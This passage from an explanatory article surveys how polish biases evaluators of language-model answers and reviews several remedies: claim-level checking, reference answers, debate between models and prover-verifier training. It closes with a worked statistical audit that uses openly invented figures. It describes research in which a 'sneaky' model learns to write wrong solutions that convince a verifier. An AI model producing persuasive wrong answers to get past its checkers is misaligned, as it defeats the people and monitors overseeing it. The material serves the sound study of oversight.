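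Removing stylistic differences may also reduce bias less than expected. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) reworded answers so that AI judges would be less likely to recognize their own. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the judges' preference for their own answers, but the preference returned when the researchers removed stylistic differences more thoroughly. The judges may have been responding to the content of the answers as well as their style.

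A safer first step is to remove only the formatting. A simple program can strip out headings, bullets and bold type without changing the words, though this may make a table or a list of steps harder to follow. Soumik recommends making the formatting of answers uniform before judging them, but didn't test this. Removing formatting would not change jargon or a confident tone.

Rewriting also hides how clear the original was, so evaluators still need to see the original if they are to mark its style.

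### Separate marks for accuracy

Asking evaluators to mark accuracy and writing separately should stop good prose from making up for errors. In practice, raters often let one impression influence both marks, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did. The news summaries that Haldar and colleagues used already had ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers on each of four criteria. The experts distinguished between the criteria, but the crowdworkers gave almost interchangeable marks across them.

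Asking AI judges for separate scores doesn't reliably improve their verdicts either. Soumik's rubric included accuracy, but on MT-Bench it changed the judges' agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes was significant. On LLMBar it lowered Llama's score by 8 points. Soumik counted the judges' final verdicts, which didn't have to follow from their separate scores. A developer who cares about accuracy could use the accuracy score instead of the verdict.

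Using different evaluators for each mark should help more, because an evaluator who sees only a list of an answer's claims can't be swayed by the transitions between them.

### Checking claims one by one

Style has little influence in claim-level checking because the evaluator never judges the answer as a whole. A model splits the answer into short factual claims, finds evidence for each one, and decides whether the evidence supports it. The answer's score is the share of its claims that have support.

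A person who spends two minutes on each claim needs an hour to check an answer with 30 claims. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of checking with a language model and Google Search. Their system agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that it was right in 76. The system also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

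The quality of the evidence matters too. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) evaluates separately whether the cited source supports each claim and whether that source is credible. A chatbot that accurately repeats an unreliable website would pass only the first test.

Claim-level checking fails mainly when an answer misleads without making a false claim. The answer might leave out a drug's most serious side effect, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its correct premises. Splitting the answer into pieces makes both problems harder to see. A developer could add a list of points that a good answer must include, but someone has to know which points belong on it.

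### Reference answers and expert raters

An evaluator who has the right answer has less need to judge by appearances. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to math questions. GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 cases with an ordinary prompt, but in only 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. Newer models would make fewer mistakes without a reference answer, but providing one could still help on questions that are hard for them.

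Reference answers work best when there is one right answer that is easy to recognize. On the Polish legal exam, GPT-4o overlooked weaknesses even when it had the correct analysis. A reference answer can also lead a judge to mark down a correct answer that takes a different approach. And developers often want an evaluation because nobody has written a good answer yet.

Experts can, to some extent, use their own knowledge as a reference answer. Wu and Aji's experts penalized major factual errors far more heavily than the crowdworkers did. Crowdworkers also differed from experts when rating news summaries, where their agreement on fluency was −0.39, which is worse than chance.

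Experts are expensive, though, and reliable mainly in their own subjects. Developers can have them check only a small sample of answers in those subjects to find out how often the cheaper evaluators are wrong.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two language models argue for different answers and an evaluator decides which is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so the evaluator doesn't have to find them alone.

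In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. A tool checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human evaluators chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Evaluators also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

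Some of this gain must come from the verified quotations, since evaluators without a debate had no access to the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate consistently beat a setup in which a single model argued for an answer that might be wrong. It also beat letting the AI judge answer directly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but that comparison gave mixed results on other tasks.

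Debate can counter style bias because polish favors neither side if both write equally well. This fails when the truth is harder to explain than the error, because the side defending the simpler, wrong answer will find it easier to write clearly.

### Solutions that are easier to check

The methods so far take the answer as given. A developer can instead train the model that writes the answers to make them easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school math problems, in repeated rounds:

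1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model learns to write correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The larger model also learns, in a separate "sneaky" role, to write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle starts again.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. Clear writing can therefore help evaluators when the developer rewards it for making errors visible.

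The model trained to write checkable solutions got fewer problems right than the model trained only for correctness. The method also needs problems with known answers during training, so it is hard to apply to legal advice or essays. And the sneaky solutions suggest that training a model only to convince a verifier, with no reward for being right, could make its mistakes more convincing.

### A worked audit

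Most of the remedies above have no direct test of whether they stop polish from making evaluators accept wrong answers. A developer could run such a test with 200 answers:

1. Collect 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, after specialists have checked them all against an independent standard.
2. Write each answer in a plain form and a polished form. Have two people who don't know the purpose of the audit confirm that both forms make the same claims with the same certainty, and replace any pair that fails.
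3. Recruit 40 evaluators and give each of them ten answers, five plain and five polished, with right and wrong ones mixed. Nobody sees the same answer twice.
4. Ask the evaluators to accept each answer, reject it or say that they can't tell. Count only the first as acceptance.

This produces 400 verdicts, one for each version of each answer, and takes about 33 hours of evaluators' time at five minutes per verdict. With an AI judge, the developer can show both versions to the same model in separate requests.

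Suppose that the 100 wrong answers produce these invented results:

| | Polished version accepted | Polished version not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Plain version not accepted | 24 | 46 |

Evaluators accepted 30 of the 100 wrong answers when they were plain and 44 when they were polished, so polish raised false acceptances by 14 percentage points. They accepted 20 answers in both forms and 46 in neither. The difference comes from the other 34 answers, of which they accepted 24 only when polished and 10 only when plain.

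If b is 10, c is 24 and n is 100, then

difference = (c − b) / n = 0.14

standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n = √(34 − 1.96) / 100 ≈ 0.057

95% confidence interval = 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.057 ≈ 0.03 to 0.25

So the audit provides fairly good evidence that polish increases false acceptances, but the increase could be anywhere from 3 to 25 points. Narrowing the margin from 11 points to 5 would take about 490 wrong answers. (The formula treats all the verdicts as independent. Some evaluators are more lenient than others, so a careful analyst would also recalculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole evaluators.)

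The acceptance rate for right answers helps explain the increase. If evaluators accepted 78 right answers in plain form and 86 in polished form, discrimination (d′) would be 1.30 for plain answers and 1.23 for polished ones, while the acceptance threshold (c) would fall from −0.12 to −0.46. This would suggest that polish made evaluators more lenient but not much worse at telling right from wrong. However, the margin of error on the change in d′ is about ±0.5, so an audit of this size could miss a considerable loss of discrimination.

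Showing that a remedy works takes a larger audit than showing that a problem exists. If the developer repeats the audit with a verification tool, using new answers and evaluators, and the gap in false acceptances shrinks from 14 points to 4, the tool appears to have removed 10 points. But both gaps are uncertain. If their standard errors are similar, the margin of error on the improvement is about 16 points, so the true improvement could be zero. With 250 wrong answers in each audit, a 10-point improvement would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The developer should also compare acceptances of right answers, because a tool that made people reject everything would close the gap completely.
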